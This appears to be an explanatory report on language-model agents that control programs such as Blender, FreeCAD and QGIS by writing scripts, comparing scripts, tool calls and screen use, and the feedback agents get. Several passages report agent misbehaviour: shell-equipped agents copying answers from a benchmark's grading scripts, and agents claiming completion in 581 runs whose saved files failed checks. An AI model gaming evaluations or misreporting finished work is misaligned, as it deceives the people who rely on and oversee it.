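# Language-model agents that control software by writing scripts: feedback, error correction and failure

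## How a language model operates a program by writing scripts

A script-writing agent is a language model that operates an existing computer program by writing code for it. Language models learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, which can be Python as well as English. Many design and engineering programs accept code as an alternative to the mouse. A few lines of Python can add a wheel to a model in Blender, a free 3D package, or widen a bracket in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design (CAD) program. A language model that can write such code can do much of what a trained user does. It can also read the program's output, correct the code and try again.

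The *host application* is the program being controlled. Its *scripting interface*, or API, is the set of commands that outside code can use to read and change it. The *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the *harness*, sends that text to the host application, returns the result to the model and ends the loop. Sometimes there is also a *wrapper*, a layer of ready-made commands between the model and the scripting interface, so that the model doesn't have to handle the interface's details.

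*If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), explains why code suits this arrangement. It defines code as "any formal language that is both machine-executable and human-interpretable", which includes fixed sets of functions as well as Python. Code usually comes with an environment that compiles or executes it and automatically returns feedback. A script with a misspelt command stops at that command, whereas an impossible step in English instructions for building a bracket can go unnoticed for years.

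### The loop, step by step

Suppose that a Blender scene contains a table whose top is 80 centimetres above the floor, and a user asks for a vase on it. The harness adds standing instructions to the request, usually with some description of the commands available, and passes the whole to the model. The model then plans. It works out in words that it needs a vase-like shape, a size and a position, and writes a script such as this:

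```python
import bpy

bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cylinder_add(
    radius=0.1, depth=0.3, location=(0, 0, 0.95))
vase = bpy.context.object
vase.name = "Vase"
print(vase.name, vase.location.z)
```

`bpy` is Blender's scripting interface. The long command adds a cylinder 30 centimetres tall with its centre at a height of 95 centimetres, so its base is at 80 centimetres. The model plans and writes the script, and the harness passes it to Blender. Blender runs it, which builds the shape, changes the document and prints the new object's name and height. The harness then adds this output, or the error message if the script crashed, to the text the model reads. It may also add a rendered picture.

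The model uses this feedback to decide whether to keep the script, revise it or abandon the plan behind it. When it finds nothing more to change, it stops writing scripts and writes that the vase is on the table. This statement is the *completion claim*, and nothing in the loop so far guarantees that it is true. If the table had been 75 centimetres high, the same script would have run without error and printed the same line, but the vase would have been five centimetres above the tabletop. The harness ends the loop when the model makes this claim, or earlier if the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

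Real systems put more steps between the request and its execution. A project post on Google's developer forum, *Control Blender 3D using Gemini/LLMs via Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, diagrams how the request "Make a tree" is handled. Google's model Gemini searches a list of commands for ones that create objects, looks up the parameters of the cone command, and then sends the command for a cone of radius 1. The first two steps serve only to find out how to make a cone. A controller program queues the command, and a small add-on inside Blender picks it up, runs it through `bpy` and returns a success message, which shows only that the command ran.

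### Background runs and live sessions

An agent can use the host application in two ways. In a *background run*, the harness starts the application afresh, normally without a window, and gives it a script. The application executes the script, writes a file and quits. *Using Blender with coding agents on macOS*, by the software developer Simon Willison, gives the command for Blender, which ends in `--background --python scene.py`. Maxon's *c4dpy Manual* describes a counterpart for Cinema 4D, the company's commercial animation package. It is a Python interpreter that first sets up a windowless copy of Cinema 4D. It takes considerably longer to start than plain Python, and this delay recurs every time the agent runs a revised script.

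In a *live session*, the application stays open and each script changes the current document. The user can watch, adjust something by hand and ask for the next change. But each script has to work on whatever the previous one left behind, including the partial changes of a script that crashed midway. A background script that builds its scene from nothing contains every step needed to produce the result, so after a crash the agent can fix the script and run it again.

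Error correction depends on whether changes persist from one script to the next, not on whether the application has a window. A background script can open the file from the previous run, add to it and save over the original. The application starts afresh each time, but the document keeps its earlier changes, so error correction works as it does in a live session.

In a live session, the model needs a channel to the running application. This is now usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server, running in or beside the application, publishes a list of commands. An MCP client, such as the desktop version of Claude or ChatGPT, reads the list and calls the commands for the model. Autodesk's *Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server* (2026), written for users of the company's building-design program, compares the protocol to USB because without it, every AI tool would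 need its own custom link to every application.

Blender offers its own MCP server. Because Blender has no built-in connection to any language model, the user installs an add-on in Blender, the MCP server and a client for the model. MCP standardizes how the client and server communicate but doesn't specify what the server's commands do, which might range from adding a cone to running any Python script. Blender's server executes the model's code without safeguards, so a script could delete the user's files or send them elsewhere. The developers recommend using a virtual machine or a computer with no sensitive data on it.

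The same documentation gives an example of a live session in which the agent only reads. Its task is to find objects in a classroom scene that have many polygons (the flat faces that make up a 3D surface) but look small from the camera. Two stand out, an alphabet with 20,000 polygons and a coat with 37,000. However, the agent's first analysis undercounted the coat's polygons because it included only the modifiers that affect Blender's working view. Modifiers are operations that Blender applies on top of an object's basic shape, and the coat has another one that doubles its polygon count.

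### From robots to 3D scenes

The idea of using scripts as actions came from robotics and games. *Code as Policies* (2022), by Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google, had a language model write Python programs that read a robot's perception of its surroundings and called its movement commands. *Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, applied the idea to a character in the game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote the character's programs, received the game's reports and error messages, and saved working programs in a library for later use.

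LLMR, a system from 2023, applied the method to a professional application, the Unity game engine. *LLMR* (De La Torre, Fang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions. A Planner breaks the request into smaller ones. For each of these, a Scene Analyzer summarises the relevant objects in the scene, and a Builder writes code in C#. An Inspector then reads the code before Unity runs it and returns a verdict with suggestions. The Builder tries again until the code passes or the limit on inspections is reached.

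Unity runs each piece of code before the Builder writes the next. De La Torre and colleagues write the new scene as Ωₙ₊₁ = R(xₙ₊₁, Ωₙ), where Ωₙ is the scene so far, xₙ₊₁ is the next piece of code and R is the act of running it. Because each piece has already run, the model can read the actual scene instead of inferring its contents from earlier code.

De La Torre and colleagues tested the system on 150 requests in an empty scene and 150 in a bathroom with about 35 objects, running each set five times. The full system's error rate was about a fifth of plain GPT-4's in the empty scene and a quarter in the bathroom. Much of this reduction came from the Inspector. Adding only the Inspector to GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt reduced errors in the empty scene from 45.0% to 13.1%. The full system was slower, averaging 91 seconds per request in the empty scene compared with 35 for plain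 GPT-4.

In this experiment, an "error" is code that fails to compile or crashes. De La Torre and colleagues chose this measure because requests such as "make the room more uplifting" have no agreed right answer. The choice is reasonable, but it counts code that runs without errors as a success even if it produces the wrong room. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewing the code prevents crashes, but it doesn't show how often the room was right. They also noticed that an Inspector with a memory of its earlier inspections became more lenient and let faulty code through, so they cleared its memory each time.

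*SceneCraft* (Hu, Iscen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses rendered images as feedback to correct its scripts. The agent turns a description into a Blender script in stages. A language model lists the objects and the relations between them, for instance that the lamps stand near the houses and the houses form a row. Each relation has a function that scores it from 0 (violated) to 1 (satisfied), and a search looks for the layout with the highest total score. Blender renders the layout. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images then compares the picture with the description, identifies the relations that are missing or wrong, and revises the script.

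Sometimes the fault lies in a scoring function. An early function for "parallel" measured only the objects' positions, and a review of the image led the model to add a term for their orientation. An outer loop collects such changes over many scenes and merges them into a library, so the agent improves without retraining the model. On a test with known spatial constraints, SceneCraft scored 88.9 against 5.6 for BlenderGPT, an earlier agent. Hu and colleagues compared two whole systems, so the gap reflects the relations, the search and the library as well as the visual feedback.

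### Where things stand in late 2026

LLMR and SceneCraft needed teams of researchers to divide the work into roles and write instructions for each. By September 2026, a general-purpose coding agent could work without those roles and instructions. In one sentence, Willison told GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, to use the copy of Blender on his Mac to render a pelican riding a bicycle. Two minutes and 39 seconds later, he had a picture, the Python script and an editable Blender file. He then asked for a background and "a lot of flair", which took just under four more minutes. His next request, to "make it a whole lot better", took another six.

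Willison then asked the agent to write down what it had learned about using Blender on his machine. It produced a short text file, called a "skill", that later sessions could read. SceneCraft's library served a similar purpose, but Willison got his file with one more prompt. His runs show that the loop now takes little work to set up. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a pelican on a bicycle has no correct dimensions and Willison could look at each picture and ask for a better one.

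Makers of commercial software have also built the connection into their programs. Maxon added an MCP server to Cinema 4D at the end of September 2026. According to Moltenbrey (2026), in *MCP*, the server is off by default, and the user chooses which of 15 groups of tools the assistant may use. The assistant's changes appear in the program's undo history, and a log on the user's computer records its commands. Stout, in *Cinema 4D MCP server*, adds that artists can separately control whether Python may run, and that Maxon officially supports the desktop versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Foley (2026), in *Every 3D artist should have an AI assistant, Maxon says*, reports that Maxon launched "agentic licences" alongside new AI tools in November.

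Outside developers were the first to connect language models to Autodesk's 3ds Max, a modelling and animation program. In February 2026, Oğulcan Sarıca released an open-source bridge that lets Claude write, debug and repeatedly fix scripts inside the program. Roberts (2026), in *3dsmax-mcp connects Claude to 3ds Max*, describes it as a tool more for automation than for building whole scenes. Beier (2026), in *Max Ultra MCP puts AI agents inside 3ds Max*, reports that another bridge followed in September and can control the viewport and rendering.

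Autodesk released its own version in November, as a preview for both 3ds Max and its sister program Maya. According to Beier (2026), in *Maya and 3ds Max gain scene-aware assistants and a faster Arnold viewport*, the built-in assistant can't change anything until the user switches that ability on. It then proposes a script, the artist reads it and clicks Allow, and each action takes up one undo step. A safe mode blocks scripts that touch files outside the scene or call system commands. The artist reviews the script before it runs, as the Inspector did in LLMR. This protects against destructive scripts, but how well it protects against wrong ones depends on whether the artist can see the error in the code. One artist whom Beier mentions also checks the changes afterwards.

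### Counting successes

A language model given the same request twice will usually write two different scripts, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Experimenters therefore repeat each task and count the successes. They judge each attempt with an *oracle*, the check that the study treats as the truth about whether a result is correct. Three measures are commonly used to summarise the attempts. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed.

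Take a task with five attempts, of which numbers 1, 2 and 4 succeed. Pass@1 comes out at 3/5, or 60%. To estimate the other two measures for k = 3, list every way of picking three attempts out of the five:

123, 124, 125, 134, 135, 145, 234, 235, 245, 345

There are ten. Every one of them contains a success, because only two attempts failed and a trio has room for a third, so the estimated Pass@3 is 10/10, or 100%. Only one trio, 124, consists entirely of successes, and the estimated Pass^3 is 1/10, or 10%. In general, with c successes in n attempts,

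Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

These estimates are rough because they come from only five attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a true 60% chance of success, Pass@3 would be 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and Pass^3 would be 0.6³ = 21.6%. The counting method gives those values on average over many batches of five, but the estimate from any one batch can be far from them, and an estimated Pass@3 of 100% does not mean that three attempts are sure to include a success.

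The right measure depends on how the results will be used. Pass@3 suits an artist who asks for three renders and keeps the best, because only one has to succeed. An engineering office that lets an agent update three drawings overnight and sends them out in the morning needs all three to be correct, so Pass^3 is the better measure. The two measures are equal when each task's outcome is the same on every attempt. If an agent always succeeds at three tasks out of five and always fails at the other two, its average Pass@1, Pass@3 and Pass^3 are all 60%, and retrying the two failed tasks doesn't help.

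## Scripts, tool calls and mouse clicks as ways to act

A language model can act on an application in three ways. It can write a *free script*, a program in a general-purpose language such as Python that can use anything in the application's scripting interface. It can make a *tool call*, which names one ready-made command and fills in its arguments, usually in JSON, a structured text format. It can also use the screen as a person does. In this case, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click, a drag or some keystrokes, and the next screenshot shows the result.

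Take an image with 40 layers in GIMP, a free photo editor. The user wants the layers numbered from the top, with the prefix `old` on hidden layers and `art` on visible ones. GIMP accepts Python, and if `image` is the open picture, three lines do the job:

```python
for number, layer in enumerate(image.get_layers(), start=1):
    prefix = "art" if layer.get_visible() else "old"
    layer.set_name(f"{prefix}_{number:02d}")
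```

The model writes the rule once. The loop applies it to every layer, the condition determines the prefix, and the variables hold the number and prefix used in the new name. The script would be the same length for 4,000 layers, and the model doesn't need to know which ones are hidden, because GIMP looks that up as the script runs.

With tool calls, the model asks for a list of the layers and then writes 40 calls like this one:

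```json
{"command": "rename_layer", "layer": 17, "name": "old_17"}
```

Many models can put all 40 calls into one response, but the model has to apply the rule itself for each call and can make a mistake each time. On the screen, renaming each layer takes a double-click, some typing and the Enter key, which adds up to 120 inputs, plus scrolling. The model also has to read each layer's visibility from a small icon. *ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) gives renaming a layer as an example of a single intention that becomes a long and brittle sequence of actions on the screen.

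The boundaries between the three are not sharp. Blender's MCP server accepts a tool call whose argument is an entire Python script, which is in effect a free script. A command typed into a terminal is effectively a tool call if the terminal accepts only a fixed list of commands. *Programmatic tool calling* is a hybrid in which the model writes loops and conditions around such a list. So the model's freedom to combine actions can vary separately from how much of the application those actions can reach. A free script offers a lot of both, so when scripts do well, it is hard to tell which is responsible.

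### The argument for scripts

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the standard argument for having agents act by writing code, an approach they call CodeAct. The argument has four premises. Models are trained on far more code than examples of any particular tool-call format. Code has loops, conditions and variables built in. Python can already operate much existing software, so nobody has to write new commands for it. When code crashes, the programming language automatically produces an error message.

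To test whether familiarity with code helps by itself, Wang and colleagues had 17 models write a single call at a time, so that loops couldn't help. Python had a modest advantage over JSON and plain text, and was the best format for 8 models. Code helped more when it could combine actions. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, it was the best format for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text, its next-best format, and needed about two fewer turns with code. A model has to program well to make use of loops, and the eight open models gained little from code. None solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

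Those models are long out of date. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Each model answered once with JSON calls and once with a Python script. Both formats could call the same functions, so the experiment isolates the effect of writing the calls as code.

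Scripts did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. The average over all 14 was slightly lower for scripts, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a line break, so Python rejected everything longer than one line. This lowered their scores by between 20 and 27 points. The other eleven models averaged 82.3% with scripts and 78.0% with JSON. Current models are therefore proficient with code, but an agent's builder should check that a particular model can get a multi-line script through the harness intact.

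Patel and colleagues also tested chains of calls, in which each call needs a value from the one before. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. The format made no difference on short chains, but scripts were 18.8 points ahead on chains of 12 or more calls. Of the 14 models, 13 finished the chain tasks faster with scripts, typically in about half the time.

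The test's functions are dummies that only repeat the arguments they receive, so the script has to calculate the circumference itself and pass it on. No function can return a result that forces the model to change its plan. The test is good evidence that models write long sequences more accurately as code, although only ten of the 52 tasks had 13 or more calls. It shows little about tasks in which the model has to react to results partway through. A Blender script can read a table's height and use it on the next line, but if the scene turns out to contain three tables, the model has to see that before it can choose one.

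Renaming layers is different because no rename depends on another. In a test of many independent calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in JSON for batches of up to 70, began to leave some out at 72 and failed every task at 100, while its scripts were complete at 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON. Either model could therefore rename 40 layers with tool calls, but a script would use fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Beyond about 26 calls, writing out each call takes more tokens than the script and its longer instructions combined. Smaller batches showed no such benefit. In the main test's categories with several independent calls, scripts averaged 14.1 points below JSON, partly because of the line-break fault.

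### Reach matters more than loops

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, come closest to separating the effect of which actions an agent can take from the effect of how it can combine them. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks through different interfaces. One offered a fixed catalogue of tool calls. Another let the model write programs with loops and conditions, but those programs could use only the tools in that catalogue. A third offered only a *shell*, the operating system's command line, from which an agent can run Python or any other installed program.

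On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, agents scored higher with the shell than with the plain catalogue, by 21.8 points with one model and 24.5 with the other. Letting agents write programs that called the catalogue's commands added only 3.5 points on average, so most of the shell's advantage came from what it let agents access. Part of that advantage may reflect gaps in the catalogue, because Mak and colleagues had to write its 60 commands themselves and didn't cover everything the shell could do.

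On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the shell raised scores by only 4.8 to 7.4 points, and programs around the catalogue produced no measurable gain. In corporate law, all the interfaces scored about the same. The usual failures were overlooked requirements, misapplied rules and wrong figures, and a better interface doesn't supply missing knowledge of contract law. Similarly, an agent that could operate FreeCAD perfectly would still design a bracket badly if it was wrong about how thick the bracket should be.

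Giving an agent more reach also gives it more ways to do the wrong thing. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts instead of doing the work, so they had to block access to those scripts. They recommend a shell where its owner can isolate it from everything else, and programs that use a fixed catalogue of tools where security rules require an approved list.

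Blender, FreeCAD and many other programs already have scripting interfaces, but those interfaces vary in quality. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) measured how much this matters by giving agents the same tasks in successive releases of six programs. In all six, both models had higher Pass@3 scores with the newest release than with the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%.

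One task was to colour a map of countries by economic output, in classes of equal width. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven classes and assemble them from low-level commands, and it gave up after 33 turns. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that needs only the class width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns. Even in the newer releases, agents spent much of their effort finding out which commands existed, and giving them the official documentation didn't consistently help. These interfaces suit developers who can spend weeks learning them, but an agent often starts afresh with every task.

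A script produces an error message automatically only when it crashes. Wu and colleagues counted 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the check. When a script combines many actions, one mistake can also make everything after it fail. In TheAgentCompany, 93.3% of individual tool calls returned success, compared with 65.2% of programs that used the same catalogue of tools.

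### Commands against the screen

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen, or graphical user interface (GUI), with agents that use ready-made commands through a command-line interface (CLI), on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent received the same instruction and starting files, and the same program checked the final state. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 48.2%.

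The command agents weren't allowed to make changes with scripts of their own, so this result doesn't show that scripts work worse. Zhou and colleagues ruled out free code to keep general programming ability out of the comparison. The agents could use a terminal to look around, but they had to make every change with commands from CLI-Anything, a collection of wrappers (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026, *CLI-Anything*). Zhou and colleagues found that the wrappers could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks that decided success. In a sample of 80 failed command runs, 93.8% failed mainly because a command was missing or didn't work as documented.

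One task, for example, was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Every screen agent succeeded, but the command agents all failed because the wrapper didn't reliably write labels into the project file. The command agents did better on a four-page diagram in draw.io. They created the pages, boxes and connectors directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

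Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 read the checking program and add the missing commands, which raised success from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is an upper limit, since the model could see what the checks required, and the new commands might not help with other tasks. Success in the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero rose from 22.4% to 81.6%, but Chrome stayed at 35.3%, far below the screen agent's 88.2%. The overall rise is best understood as a measure of how much of each application the wrapper covered. In CAD and 3D work, the category closest to this report's subject, the command agent was ahead of the screen agent even with the original wrapper, at 67.3% against 46.9%.

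Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, let their command agent write Python and use the shell as well as the wrapper. They first removed 19 of their 33 applications because the tasks didn't suit a terminal, which left 343 tasks. The results of the two comparisons are:

| Comparison | How the agent acted | Model | Success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 tasks | Screen | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 s |
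| | Wrapper only | GPT-5.5 | 48.2% | 188 s |
| | Wrapper with missing commands added | GPT-5.5 | 69.3% | 163 s |
| Wei and colleagues, 343 tasks | Screen | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 s |
| | Screen | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 s |
| | Wrapper, shell and Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 s |

The two Claude rows give the most useful comparison because they use the same model. With code, the agent was more than four times as fast, but its success rate was 5.8 points lower. Missing commands can't fully explain the lower success rate, since the agent could write its own. The tasks may have favoured the screen. Zhou and colleagues, who used tasks from the same collection, had to rewrite the instructions for a fair comparison because they gave step-by-step directions for the screen. Wei and colleagues offer another plausible explanation, that the screen gives the model useful information.

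### The case for the screen

When someone adds a track or a shape with the mouse, the program fills in a name, an identifier and sensible settings chosen by its designers. An agent that writes commands often has to supply these itself. Zhou and colleagues found command agents that built the right object but gave it the wrong identifier or default name, or that guessed at rules they couldn't see. The screen also shows which document is open, what the user has selected and which operations come next. This may be why the best screen agent's success rate varied less across the twelve kinds of work, from 43% to 88%, compared with 10% to 100% for the best command agent.

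Scripts can't control every program. Xie and Chen replaced the screen with structured commands in 15 applications, but their method needs a readable file format, a scripting interface or a network service. If a closed program has none of these, the agent can only use the screen. Developers can sometimes add an interface themselves. Yang and colleagues did this for Slay the Spire II with a small bridge that runs inside the game, reports its state and accepts commands such as playing a card. That is a lot of work for one program, and software licences don't always permit it.

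The argument that models click too inaccurately to use the screen is much weaker than it once was. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same Gemini model the same operations either as on-screen controls or as text commands. The four tasks were finding a destination in a 3D building, finding one with the help of a guide, marking part of a 3D scan and picking out moving objects in a video. Scores with the two methods were within four points of each other on every task, and the on-screen controls scored higher on two.

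Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well through either interface, though perhaps not equally fast. Their experiment supports this for cases where both interfaces offer the same operations, which they ensured by building the software themselves. The operations in Blender's window and its scripting interface correspond less closely. The experiment's tasks also didn't require the kind of repetition that a loop removes. Their agent could send up to 16 inputs at once, so it would need at least eight rounds to send the 120 inputs for the 40 layers, even if every click hit its target.

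Xie and Chen report by far the largest gap in the other direction. On 380 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 81.6% with their structured commands and 6.6% with the screen. Only the command prompts included hints taken from the checking program, but in a smaller test the hints made a difference of 3 tasks out of 30, so they can't account for most of the gap. Still, 6.6% is a strange result for a model that reached 59.1% and 75.2% on the screen in the other two experiments. Xie and Chen say their tasks are deliberately harder and include complete workflows, which would hurt an agent that needs many clicks for each step. Their result is therefore better evidence about long tasks than about using the screen in general.

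Agents using structured commands struggled with work that depends on how a picture looks. GPT-5.4 didn't fully complete any of 24 difficult photo-editing tasks in GIMP with these commands. In a separate test on 44 GIMP tasks, adding screenshots barely changed the average score, apparently because seeing the photo wasn't enough when the available commands couldn't express the edit.

### How a wrapper for Blender is built

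To build a wrapper with the CLI-Anything method, a developer or coding agent looks for where a program keeps its data and for any scripting or export functions it already has. In Blender, `bpy` provides both. The wrapper that Yang and colleagues describe has 53 public commands, grouped by subject, such as objects, materials, cameras, lights and rendering. An agent might write `object add cube --name Body` and then `modifier add bevel --object 0` to round the cube's edges.

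These commands edit a JSON file that describes the scene, rather than changing anything in Blender straight away, and the wrapper checks that each value is allowed. The model can read this file after each command, compare it with an earlier version and undo a change, whereas it can't simply read Blender's own binary files. When the agent asks for a picture, the wrapper translates the whole description into a `bpy` script, runs it in a background copy of Blender and checks that an image file has appeared. Blender therefore runs a script in either case, but with the wrapper a fixed translator writes it, so the model has fewer chances to misuse `bpy`.

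However, the agent can only do what the wrapper's developers wrote commands for. This wrapper covers eight of Blender's dozens of modifier types. An agent that needs one of the others can't add it through the wrapper, although a line of `bpy` would add it.

To measure the effect of such gaps, Wu and colleagues used CLI-Anything to generate wrappers for eight programs and gave 368 tasks to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. The model solved 17.4% of the tasks with the wrappers and 68.5% with each program's own scripting interface. In Blender the figures were 8.6% and 54.3%. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with the wrappers. The experiment therefore hardly tested how well ready-made commands work when they exist.

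### Commands designed for agents

Wu and colleagues used what they had learned from comparing old and new releases to build a more complete alternative, called ANIS. They concluded that an agent needs to be able to find the available operations, that each operation should correspond to something a user would want done, and that the agent should be able to read back whatever it can change. Existing interfaces often don't allow the last of these. QGIS, for instance, has a command that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that reports it.

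ANIS collects possible operations from the running program, including its menus, and a language model writes a command for each. The system then runs the command, saves the file, reopens it, and keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where the program allows it, every command that sets a property has a matching command that reads it. Because there can be thousands of commands, ANIS groups them by the kind of object they affect and shows short summaries before the details. Generating the commands took 17 to 36 hours per program.

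Later, ANIS looks for sequences of operations that agents use repeatedly, and turns those with a common purpose into single commands. For example, making a printed map in QGIS takes one operation to create the page and four more to add the map, legend, scale bar and title. ANIS combined these five operations into one command.

On the same 368 tasks, DeepSeek solved 72.3% with the basic commands and 74.5% with the combined ones. It solved 68.5% with the programs' own scripting interfaces. The commands made a much bigger difference to token use, which fell by about 73% even with only the basic ones. The commands for reading things back improved success more than the combined commands did. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the reading commands, success fell from 72.3% to 60.3%.

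Xie and Chen found a bigger improvement in the office suite LibreOffice, where their structured commands beat the suite's own scripting interface by 28 to 38 points. But in draw.io, the commands did no better than the existing MCP server with one model and worse with another. Adding structured commands seems to help most when the existing interface is low-level, and to add little when the program already has a good interface for agents.

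Blender and FreeCAD were the two programs in which ANIS didn't beat ordinary scripts. Even with the combined commands, it scored 51.4% against 54.3% in Blender and 77.4% against 96.8% in FreeCAD. Many operations in these programs work only under certain conditions. A Blender command may need a particular object selected and a particular editing mode switched on, and a FreeCAD operation may need a sketch that another feature refers to. When ANIS tried such operations without this setup, they failed, and it left them out. A free-form script can create the right conditions before running the operation, so an agent in either program still needs to be able to write scripts, even if ready-made commands handle the routine steps more efficiently.

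## What the application reports back: errors, measurements and images

After each script, the harness can pass four kinds of feedback to the model. *Error text* is the message from a failed command, usually a *traceback*, which gives the error and the line where it occurred. *Printed output and logs* are the lines that a script or the host application writes as it runs. A *state readout* is the numbers or lists that the host application reports about its contents, such as object names, positions and volumes. A *rendered image* is a picture of the document from a chosen camera.

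### What each kind can show

Error text identifies precisely which command failed. *VETR* (2026), a paper on an agent that edits graphics programs, gives an example in which GPT-5.6-luna had one attempt at rewriting a scene for Blender 3.6. One line of the script set a material property called "Specular IOR Level", which doesn't exist in that version, so the script stopped with a `KeyError` that contained the name. The message didn't give the correct name for Blender 3.6, "Specular". A traceback also covers only the first fault, because the script stops there. A later line set the rendering engine to one introduced in Blender 4.2, so the script would have crashed again even with the property fixed.

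Printed output can show what happened during a run, such as how many positions a placement routine tried before it failed. But it contains only what the code was written to print, and it can be false. A script that ends with `print("Lamp is on the table")` prints that sentence wherever the lamp is. If the script stores a height in a variable and prints the variable, the output shows only the intended height. Printing `lamp.location.z` gives a state readout, even though it arrives as printed text, because Blender looks up the value in the document.

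State readouts can cover far more than positions. *BlenderFORGE* (2026) describes an isolated copy of Blender for training agents, which exports the position and orientation of every object, the settings of materials and lights, and the values that control how far a surface bends towards a stored shape. A CAD program can also report volumes, areas and the number of faces and edges. These values are exact, but each describes only one property, and someone has to decide which properties to check. *CADSmith* (2026), which describes an agent that designs parts, calls such measurements "exact but blind to global shape coherence".

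A harness can also clean up what the application returns. In *TOOLCAD*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that FreeCAD's responses mixed code fragments with messages and didn't clearly show what each step had achieved. They put every response into a structured message with the label "success" or "fail" and a plain description of the result. They also gave the model a current list of the shapes in the document, because these may differ from what its earlier commands specified. Even so, a step labelled "success" may have changed nothing. For example, FreeCAD can subtract a cylinder from a plate it doesn't touch, which leaves the plate unchanged but raises no error. Comparing the plate's volume before and after would reveal this.

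A rendered image shows many things at once, including faults that nobody thought to measure, such as a sofa facing the wall or a cup as large as a chair. But it doesn't show anything hidden behind or inside another object, and it doesn't give exact distances.

### A floating lamp

Suppose an agent has added a lamp to a table in Blender, and the script finished without an error. To find out where the lamp is, the agent can read each object's *bounding box*, the smallest box, aligned with the axes, that encloses it:

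```python
import bpy
from mathutils import Vector

def span(name, axis):
    obj = bpy.data.objects[name]
    values = [(obj.matrix_world @ Vector(corner))[axis]
              for corner in obj.bound_box]
    return min(values), max(values)

for name in ("Tabletop", "Lamp"):
    x, z = span(name, 0), span(name, 2)
    print(f"{name}: x {x[0]:.2f} to {x[1]:.2f}, "
          f"z {z[0]:.2f} to {z[1]:.2f}")
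```

Blender stores the corners in each object's own coordinates, and `matrix_world` converts them to those of the scene. The harness returns two lines, in metres:

```
Tabletop: x -0.60 to 0.60, z 0.71 to 0.75
Lamp: x 0.55 to 0.75, z 0.80 to 1.20
```

The lamp's lowest point is at 0.80 and the top of the table is at 0.75, so the lamp floats 0.05 above the table. Its right side is at x = 0.75 and the table ends at x = 0.60, so it overhangs by 0.15. An overhang isn't always a mistake, since a wide shade can extend past the table while the base stands on it. But the middle of this lamp is at x = 0.65, which is past the edge, so the lamp couldn't stand there if it is symmetrical.

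The agent has to lower the lamp by 0.05 and move it left by at least 0.15. Moving it by exactly 0.15 would leave it flush with the edge, so the agent adds a margin of 0.05:

```python
lamp = bpy.data.objects["Lamp"]
lamp.location.x -= 0.20
lamp.location.z -= 0.05
bpy.context.view_layer.update()
```

The last line makes Blender recalculate `matrix_world`. Without it, a second readout in the same script would print the old numbers, and the agent might move the lamp again. With it, the second readout is:

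```
Tabletop: x -0.60 to 0.60, z 0.71 to 0.75
Lamp: x 0.35 to 0.55, z 0.75 to 1.15
```

The gap is now zero and the lamp's right side is 0.05 inside the edge. The agent should check y the same way. The example leaves out that check because the lamp already fits in that direction.

A picture would have been less useful for this correction. A view from directly above shows the overhang but hides the gap. In a side view 1,000 pixels wide that covers four metres, the gap is about 12 pixels high, and a five-millimetre gap would be about one pixel. Even a model that notices the gap has to estimate from the picture how far to lower the lamp.

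Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2026), in *Inhabitant*, studied an agent that directs a simulated person around an apartment. When the person's hand closes a few centimetres from a cube, pictures show that it missed but not by how much. The agent can request the distance and move the hand's target by that amount. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed 74 of 75 household tasks. Without measurements, it moved less precisely and was less reliable at recognising that a task was finished. But when it had all the feedback and could not specify positions, it failed most of the tasks.

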